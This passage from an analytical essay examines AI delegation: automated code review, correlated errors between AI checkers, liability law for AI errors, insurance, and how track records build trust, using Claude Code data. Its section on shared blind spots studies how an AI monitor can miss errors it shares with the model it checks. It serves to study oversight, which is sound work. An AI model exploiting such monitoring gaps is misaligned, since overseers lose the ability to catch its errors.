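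This weakens the delay argument. If a new model suddenly produced several times as much work, reviewers would have the least time per item when they knew least about the model's mistakes. Some firms would hold work back until someone could read it. The company that He and colleagues studied instead let more changes through with an automated review or a silent approval, and its waiting times began to fall within about a year of the new target.

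It is unclear whether this made the company's software worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects and outages. In the Faros data that Osmani cites, incidents per change rose by 242.7%. If quality at the company did hold up, either the lost human reviews had been catching little or the automated reviewers made up for them.

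Reviewers may think they are more careful than they are. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that if they still had doubts, they would be more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change than from a human-written one. In records of actual reviews, He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled as AI-written changes multiplied.

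### Can automated checkers take over?

Automated reviewers don't get tired, and they have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to public software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent in February 2026 named the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, did so 71.9% of the time. On average, it took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per change.

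Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes were merged and missed the other half. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people caught and 64.2% of those they missed. Together, people and the agent would have caught 82.1%. That figure depends on the even split, which results from how the researchers chose the bugs and doesn't measure how good reviewers usually are. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody found.

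The agents' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the change itself, and finding the rest took knowledge of the wider project. People were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs. A firm could use this difference to decide which changes its human reviewers should read.

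Automated review hasn't yet reduced the burden on human reviewers. Newman and colleagues found that although 78% of developers who used AI to review code said it had improved the quality of their reviews, they had no less trouble keeping up than developers who didn't use it. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The AI's comments also need checking, and 89% of developers who responded to such comments said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

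### Shared blind spots

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models will both accept a false claim, so that neither exposes the other's mistake. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

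Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept five of every 1,000 false claims if their errors were independent. If the weaker model also made every error that the better one made, they would both accept 50. The correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured in one of their tests fall between these two cases.

| Relation between the two models' errors | False claims both accept, per 1,000 |
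|---|---|
| Independent | 5 |
| Correlation of 0.26 (average for models from different families) | 22 |
| Correlation of 0.36 (average for models from the same family) | 29 |
| Complete overlap | 50 |

Choosing a checker from a different family of models made little difference in one test. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. Under another method of reading the models' judgments, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A checker's own accuracy mattered at least as much as how different it was from the model it checked. The test used openly available models and simple true-or-false claims, so the exact numbers may not carry over to agents that review code.

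Better models may also make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that people may hand more oversight to AI just as its errors become more alike.

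Shared errors can still become rarer as models improve. If the two error rates in the table halved to 5% and 2.5% while the correlation rose to 0.5, about 18 false claims per 1,000 would get past both models, fewer than the 22 for models from different families. An imperfect AI checker may be much better than the person it replaces, as it was in Anthropic's experiment.

But that experiment could not reveal blind spots that the automated check shares with Claude, because researchers had planted the dangerous commands. To find them, a company would have to look for Claude's own mistakes that the check let through and that came to light later. Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026 and, without waiting for years of such evidence, began making it the default for individual and team plans in August. It remained optional for large organizations at first. According to Anthropic's *Choose a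 permission mode*, it is now the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

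## Liability: who pays for the error

A reviewer who approves a dangerous command without reading it may be held responsible for the damage. Courts usually decide who pays only after an AI error has done harm, but firms and professionals try to predict that decision before they deploy AI. How much they may have to pay depends on which legal rule applies, how likely a victim is to claim, and how much of the cost they can pass to someone else.

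### Negligence, product liability and professional duty

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a clerk's check costs an airline $2 per refund and lowers the chance of a $1,000 error from 1% to 0.2%. The check prevents $8 of harm per refund on average, so an airline that skipped it would probably be negligent. If the check cost $20, the airline could reasonably skip it, and a customer who lost money might have no claim in negligence.

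Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The victim often doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to show a defect, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. All language models make some mistakes, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect. US courts have begun to apply these rules to AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. *AI as a Product* also notes that an AI system can change after release, so a court may have to decide which version was defective.

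Doctors, lawyers and engineers have a professional duty to meet the standard of competent colleagues, and that duty stays with them whatever tools they use. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it even if an AI wrote every word.

Employers also normally pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable under this rule only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent doing an employee's job has no legal duties to breach, so a victim usually has to show that the company itself did something wrong.

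More than one party may be liable for the same error. If an airline's AI agent leaks a passenger's address, the passenger might blame the airline for poor supervision and the developer for an unsafe design. The two companies can agree in advance how to split the cost, and software suppliers commonly limit what they will pay. Hydari and Muzaffar predict that firms will keep work in-house when its results are expensive to check or responsibility for it is hard to transfer. They expect some firms to divide a job, for example by letting an outside agent draft legal documents while keeping control of what is filed in court.

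### The doctor who follows the AI

In 2019, Price, Gerke and Cohen explained in the medical journal *JAMA* what liability a doctor faces when an AI recommends an unusual drug dose. A doctor who ignores the AI and gives the standard dose has usually met the legal standard of care, even if the AI was right and the patient does worse. A doctor who follows the AI when it is wrong may have to defend a lawsuit. The doctor's safest course is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

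In a simple example, standard treatment works for 80% of patients and all failures are equally bad, so patients are better off with the AI's advice whenever it works more than 80% of the time. The doctor values each success at 10 units, which makes standard treatment worth an average of 8. If a failure costs the doctor an average of *K* units in liability after following the AI but nothing after standard treatment, the break-even rule gives the doctor a threshold of (*K* + 8)/(*K* + 10) instead of 80%.

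The table compares this rule with two others.

| Average liability cost of a failure (*K*) | Doctor pays only after following the AI | Doctor pays after any failure | Doctor pays only after ignoring the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 93% | 80% | 40% |

If *K* is 20 and the AI's advice works for 90% of patients, a doctor who pays only for failures after following it will reject it, and treatment will fail for ten more patients in every hundred. Heavy liability has this effect only when it is unequal. If the doctor pays the same for every failure, the threshold stays at 80% however large the payment, because the doctor can't reduce the risk of paying by choosing the treatment that works less often.

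The last column shows the opposite danger. If using AI became standard practice and courts blamed doctors only for ignoring it, a doctor might follow advice that was worse than standard treatment. Courts can also raise the standard before an industry does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. But courts usually give more weight to customary practice in medicine than in other fields.

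Jurors may judge the doctor less harshly than the first column suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice lowered the doctor's risk of blame. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. The participants read short scenarios, whereas a real jury would hear experts from both sides. Still, if doctors overestimate the legal danger of following an AI, their fear could limit its use more than the law does.

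### A chatbot, invented citations and a car crash

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the company that deployed the chatbot paid for its error. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the website correctly said that he could not. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defense, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

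Courts usually hold lawyers responsible for filing invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up. Legal scholar Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about similar mistakes. It had about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that writes about legal AI.

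The total thus tripled in a little over nine months, even though a lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists. Specialized software doesn't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which legal tools that search real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. It also describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their citations exist and are accurate. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the list doesn't show how many lawyers avoid AI because they fear a fine. But it does show that many people have delegated work to AI without checking the results, despite being clearly and personally responsible for them.

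The Tesla case was about product liability. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the "ultimate question" as how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. A 2016 Tesla advertisement had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

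In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from the company and $200 million in punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot.

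The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't face such a penalty when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce Tesla's total from $243 million to about $172 million.

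### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

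The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a passenger who was wrongly refused a refund or a company whose agent made a bad purchase. Their claims depend on contracts and national law.

A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove negligence. A court could sometimes have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the difficulty of dividing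 responsibility between the companies that build an AI system and those that use it.

In the United States, victims still rely mainly on state law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the most ambitious federal proposal on liability is the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into another company's computers without being told to, that company could claim compensation from the developer. The act is still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that states could adopt stronger protections.

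Other proposals would also move costs toward developers. The draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a company that deploys a system could be liable for modifying or misusing it, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill that would hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable and cancel contracts that made their customers cover the cost.

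Some lawmakers want to protect developers instead. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers that disclose how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain liable for errors in their own work, according to The Independent. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from claims over critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

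The RISE Act would give the developer less reason to worry about an error, but the doctor would still have most to fear from unusual advice. A law that instead let the doctor recover the cost of an error from the developer would bring the doctor's threshold closer to the patient's. It would also give the developer a reason to withhold the system until it was more reliable, or to charge more for it.

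### Insurance for AI errors

Insurance lets a firm exchange the risk of a large, unpredictable loss for a regular payment. An older business policy might cover an AI error if it doesn't exclude one, but insurers have started to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. A firm whose policy excludes AI errors has to pay for them itself or buy separate insurance.

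Insurers hesitate to cover AI errors partly because they have little claims history to price from. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and each error costs $100,000. The average annual loss is $100,000 if the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, but $1 million if it fails once in 1,000. An insurer that can't tell which rate is right will charge for the worse one or refuse coverage. One faulty update to a popular model could also cause losses at thousands of firms in the same week, whereas house fires in different cities are mostly independent.

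Some insurers now address the lack of history by testing a system before they cover it. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The policy can pay for legal claims if a model's performance falls well below the level Armilla found in its initial assessment. It might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it might not pay for a single mistake by a chatbot that still performed as expected, although the customer's loss would be the same.

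AIUC, an American startup, links insurance for AI agents to a standard that covers areas including security, safety, reliability and accountability. A company has to pass an audit and tests of its agent. Insurers also commonly ask where a firm uses AI, who oversees it and what records it keeps. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability, because they can show what precautions they took. But records can also help a victim prove that a company knew about a fault, so a firm with weak safeguards may prefer to keep fewer records.

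### Does liability slow deployment?

The best evidence that legal risk can slow the adoption of a useful technology comes from hospitals' electronic medical records. These records can improve care, but they also give lawyers detailed evidence. In *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (2014), Miller and Tucker compared US states before and after they made electronic records easier to use in court. Hospitals were about one third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after such a change. The change did not make the technology any worse, so the hospitals were probably reacting to the expected cost of lawsuits.

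Doctors also adjust their treatments to the legal standard. Frakes (2013) studied states that switched from comparing doctors with local colleagues to comparing them with doctors nationwide. The gap between these states' treatment rates and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%, with no measurable change in patients' health. This supports the doctor example's assumption that many doctors do what the law treats as normal. It also suggests that a legal change could speed up the use of medical AI once AI became part of normal practice.

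Liability can also spread through a supply chain. Lawsuits in the late 1980s and early 1990s made it riskier for US companies to supply the plastics used in medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for new implants then fell sharply, even though the risk had increased most for the suppliers. AI developers are in a similar position to those suppliers when they provide models to hospitals or airlines. If they feared claims over every use, they might prohibit the riskiest uses, and a hospital willing to accept the risk could lose access to the model.

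Moderate liability may encourage invention. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that US manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs spent more on research and development as those costs rose, probably to make safer products. Spending fell only when liability costs were very high. At the average level in their data, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. This is better evidence about invention than about how quickly customers adopted the products, but a safer product also meets a buyer's reliability threshold sooner.

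None of these studies measured AI use. Together they make it plausible that liability delays AI in hospitals, where professionals can fall back on an accepted alternative, but they don't show how long the delay is. The rising number of false citations suggests that any such effect is weaker in law. A lawyer who uses AI to write a filing saves hours immediately, while a fine is uncertain and often small.

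Some supporters of liability rules expect them to speed up adoption, because buyers can rely on compensation. Suppose an airline gains $10 from each correct decision by an agent and loses $1,000 from each error. It doesn't know whether the agent fails 0.5% of the time or 2%, so it waits. If the developer agrees to pay for every error, the airline can start at once. At a 0.5% error rate, the guarantee costs the developer $5 per task, which it can recover in the price while leaving the airline a profit. At 2%, the guarantee costs $20 per task, more than the $10 the airline gains from a correct decision. A developer that knows its agent is reliable can therefore offer a guarantee that a less reliable competitor can't afford.

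Developers have used such promises to attract customers. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offered to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over AI output, but not against other kinds of claims. The companies evidently thought fear of lawsuits was discouraging buyers, though it is unclear how many customers they gained as a result. Even if someone else paid the compensation, an airline would still get bad publicity after an agent's mistake, and a doctor could still face a disciplinary hearing.

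Immunity could also encourage deployment by removing the developer's risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to grant immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. But errors would still cause the same losses, and the buyer or the victim would have to bear them. A cautious buyer may therefore wait longer to adopt the system.

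A liability rule has little effect if victims rarely use it. In a study of New York hospitals in the 1980s, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Few passengers would go to a tribunal over C$812, as Moffatt did. Suppose each error by an airline's AI agent costs a customer $1,000, but only one customer in 20 recovers the money. The airline then loses an average of $50 per error. If it gains $10 per success and has no other use for its time, it will deploy the agent once it is right about 83% of the time. If it had to pay for every error, it would wait until the agent was right about 99% of the time. To help more victims recover their losses, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would allow class actions, in which many people with small losses sue together, and prohibit forced arbitration.

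Courts also take a long time to decide who pays. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the jury's verdict, and Tesla sold driver-assistance software throughout. After an abrupt gain in AI capability, a hospital with a large budget to lose might wait for the first judgments before using the new systems. A startup worth $5 million has less reason to wait, because it can't lose more than that whether its agent causes $5 million of harm or $500 million. Unless the law requires companies to carry enough insurance, the riskiest early uses may come from those that couldn't pay for the damage.

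## How a track record earns delegation

Most firms decide how far to rely on an AI system without waiting for the courts. They try it on small or supervised jobs and give it more to do if it does well. How long this takes depends on how rare an error they need to rule out and whether the system changes while they watch it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust means being willing to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so either can exist without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* adds that trust makes a person vulnerable. An airline risks little from its AI agent's mistakes while a clerk checks every refund, but it becomes vulnerable to them when it removes the clerk.

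Over-trust means relying on a system for a task when its success rate is below the reliability threshold, and under-trust means refusing to rely on it when the rate is above the threshold. If the airline again gains $10 from each correct refund decision and loses $1,000 from each error, the threshold is about 99%. If the agent is right 98% of the time, letting it act alone loses the airline an average of $10.20 per refund. If the agent is right 99.5% of the time, refusing to use it means giving up an average of $4.95 per refund.

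Trusting AI too much is easier to notice than trusting it too little, because it causes visible failures. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Ford handed vehicle quality checks to automated systems, then put 350 experienced engineers back on quality in June 2026. A Ford vice president said the company had mistakenly thought that introducing AI would be enough to produce a high-quality product. A company that trusts its AI too little misses out on savings but has no such incident to report. News reports are therefore a poor guide to which mistake is more common.

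### What a clean record proves

The airline doesn't know its agent's true failure rate, but it can count failures. Suppose the agent fails each task with probability *f*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

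Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so:

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tasks without a failure, the airline can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication has shown only that their complication rate is probably below 5%.

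The wait depends on how rare a failure has to be and how often the task comes up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 tasks a day | Time at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8 years | 410 years |

For common tasks with moderate stakes, such as small refunds, an agent could build a sufficient track record within days. Building one takes very long when the task is rare or a single failure would be a disaster, which is why proving a driverless car safe takes so many miles. So a missing track record is a weak reason to expect a long delay in most office work, but a strong one for a few dangerous jobs.

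These are also the best cases, in which the agent never fails during the trial. If it fails once, it needs about 4,700 tasks in total to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. If it fails twice, it needs about 6,300. An agent that only just meets the standard will probably not pass. One that fails once in 2,000 tasks is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. An agent would have to fail less than once in about 58,000 tasks to have a 95% chance.

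A firm doesn't always need 95% confidence. The rule of three gives a cautious upper limit, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. It recommends estimating the risk from all the available information instead. If the airline initially considers every failure rate equally likely, the estimated chance that the next task fails after *n* successes is 1/(*n* + 2). An airline that requires 99% reliability should then start using the agent after about 100 trials without a failure, rather than the 300 required by the rule of three. Good results from a similar agent could justify starting sooner.

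Adding upper limits together can also mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the combined limit is more pessimistic than the 95% level suggests. Suppose an agent uses ten tools on every job, and each tool has worked 3,000 times without a failure. The upper limit on each tool's failure rate is one in 1,000, so the limits add up to one in 100 for the whole job. But if all ten tools failed as often as their limits allow, 30,000 uses without a failure would be extremely unlikely. If the tools fail independently, the correct 95% limit for the whole job is about one in 1,000.

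### Building a record faster

Ten thousand copies of an AI agent, each handling 300 refunds, could decide three million in a day, which would take a human employee decades. This is a large advantage over earlier technologies, which needed a separate machine for each simultaneous trial. A developer whose agent works for many companies can also pool their results, so a new customer can start with an existing track record.

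Trials provide less evidence if they resemble one another. Suppose the airline runs 3,000 trials, 100 for each of 30 kinds of booking, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given kind. The airline then has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit on the share of kinds the agent fails on is about 10%, not 0.1%. It would learn more from trying 300 kinds of booking once each.

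Simulation allows trials without risk to customers. The airline can copy its booking system, invent passengers and let the agent issue them simulated refunds. The results depend on whether the invented passengers behave like real ones. Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI systems before release said that at least one had passed internal tests and then failed a customer within the past year. This suggests that firms commonly find problems in real use that their tests missed, but 61% isn't a failure rate for tests, because the survey doesn't show how many systems passed and then worked well.

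Near misses, errors that could have caused harm but didn't, make it possible to estimate the risk of rare disasters from a shorter record. Suppose the agent picks the wrong passenger's booking once in 1,000 tasks, and one such mistake in 100 would leak private data if nobody stopped it. The airline can estimate the risk of a leak at one in 100,000 tasks after perhaps 30,000 tasks and 30 wrong bookings, without waiting for a leak. The estimate is only as good as the one-in-100 figure, which may be a guess, and it leaves out leaks with other causes.

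The clerk who checks the agent's drafts can record its performance as part of the job, counting each correction as a near miss and each draft the clerk would have written the same way as a success. Supervised use thus builds the record that may later justify removing the supervision. But a clerk who approves drafts without reading them also produces a clean record, which is no evidence that the agent is reliable.

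### Losing a record

A track record applies to a particular model doing a particular task. If the developer replaces the model every four months, a firm with 20 tasks a day will see only about 2,400 before it has to start a new record. It would never reach the 3,000 trials without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. This is another reason to keep an old model running beside its replacement, as some of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied did.

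A firm can recover part of the lost record by running the new model on old cases. If the two models agree on 2,990 of 3,000 past refunds, staff need to examine only the ten on which they differ. This works for tasks the old model could already do. An abrupt gain in capability would also make new tasks possible, and the firm would have no old cases of those to compare.

The task can change while the model stays the same. The airline might rewrite its refund policy or begin selling tickets in another country. Customers may also discover which stories persuade the agent to pay a refund, and share them with other people. The past record would then overstate the agent's reliability, because earlier customers weren't trying to exploit this weakness.

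Failures that all copies share are the most serious problem for pooled records. The rule of three assumes that each trial is a separate chance to fail. If a flaw appears only on February 29, a million copies can run without an error for three years and then all fail on the same morning. Running more copies doesn't help find the flaw, since it doesn't affect any of them before that date. A firm that might face such a failure needs protection that doesn't depend on the record, such as a daily limit on total refunds.

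### How Claude Code users extend their trust

The best evidence that people delegate more as they gain experience comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

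Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though people with more experience may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, so the most difficult work may get less supervision for reasons unrelated to trust.

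Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked before stopping. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases. If it depended only on what the models could do, it should have jumped with each release, so Anthropic suggests that users were gradually building trust, taking on more ambitious work and benefiting from product improvements.

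Anthropic calls the result a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument, according to The Decoder. All three have a commercial interest in persuading customers to ask more of AI. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasts this with the longest turns in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, but acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable because METR's is in human working time. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, so some of the apparent overhang may be sensible caution.

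If trust does explain the smooth growth, it supports the delay argument in one respect, because users didn't immediately use everything a new model offered. But nearly doubling in three months is fast, and it suggests that users carried some of their trust in Claude over from one version to the next, rather than starting from zero with each new model as a strict reading of the statistics would require.

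The rise from 20% to 40% is hard to interpret because users choose how long to keep using Claude Code. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve everything automatically and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using it but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behavior. Anthropic compared users at different stages and didn't report how much of the rise came from individuals changing their habits.

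Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence for this kind of selection. It examined about 400,000 sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, while one from an expert led to 12. People who know their subject therefore delegate more and persist longer, and they might do so even if they had never seen Claude's record. The study doesn't show how much selection affects the earlier result, though, because people who give up on a session may still keep using the product.

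Manual approval was still the default at the time of the February study, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users learning how to change the setting rather than trusting Claude more. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, so a user who lets Claude work without asking may now just have left the settings alone. Any later rise in automatic approval will therefore be weaker evidence of trust than the February figures are.

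The longest turns had also become somewhat shorter by mid-February. One possible reason is that Claude Code's user base had doubled since January. People may also have returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. Changes in the mix of users and tasks can easily change the trend. Anthropic also warns that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where an agent's work is harder to check.

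### Did companies lose trust in August?

VentureBeat's surveys seem to show the opposite. The share of agent-using firms that allowed unreviewed changes to live systems, or were preparing to, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The samples were small. July's had 108 firms (Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake*, 2026), and August's had 140 respondents, 16% of whom had no autonomous agents (Plumb). If the samples were random, the 19-point drop would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

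But VentureBeat drew its samples from readers and panel members who chose to answer, not at random, and different people answered each time. Differences between the groups might therefore explain the drop. A higher proportion of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, 53% compared with 44% in July, but that doesn't explain it, because the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

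The share was probably about the same in June as in July, before it fell. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that 66% of 157 firms surveyed in June allowed unreviewed production changes or were preparing to, but this figure appears to include firms without agents. Another 22% ruled out such changes, which leaves about 12% who presumably had no agents or were unsure. Without that 12%, the June share is about 75%, the same as in July.

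Firms' plans changed more than their practice. Among all respondents, the share that already allowed unreviewed changes was 34% in June and 27% in August, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. The share preparing to allow them fell from 33% to 20%. Some firms may have postponed removing human review, while most of those that had already removed it seem not to have brought it back. A third or fourth survey with the same result would be much better evidence of a loss of trust than a single fall.

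According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the July survey also found that firms whose AI had passed internal tests and then failed a customer trusted automated tests less than other firms did. Yet they were moving faster to remove human review. Perhaps they had decided that their reviewers weren't catching the errors either. A simpler explanation is that firms that use agents heavily have more chances to see one fail and also more reason to automate. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that failures lead firms to remove human review faster.

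### When people see an algorithm make a mistake

Experiments can separate the effect of seeing an error from the effect of using AI a lot. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a person's forecasts and a statistical model's, on tasks such as predicting how well business students would do, and paid them more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes.

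Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible, because participants in the later study generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start with high expectations of a machine and be disappointed when it makes mistakes. But professional forecasters in the later study gave little weight to the algorithm's advice from the start, which made them less accurate.

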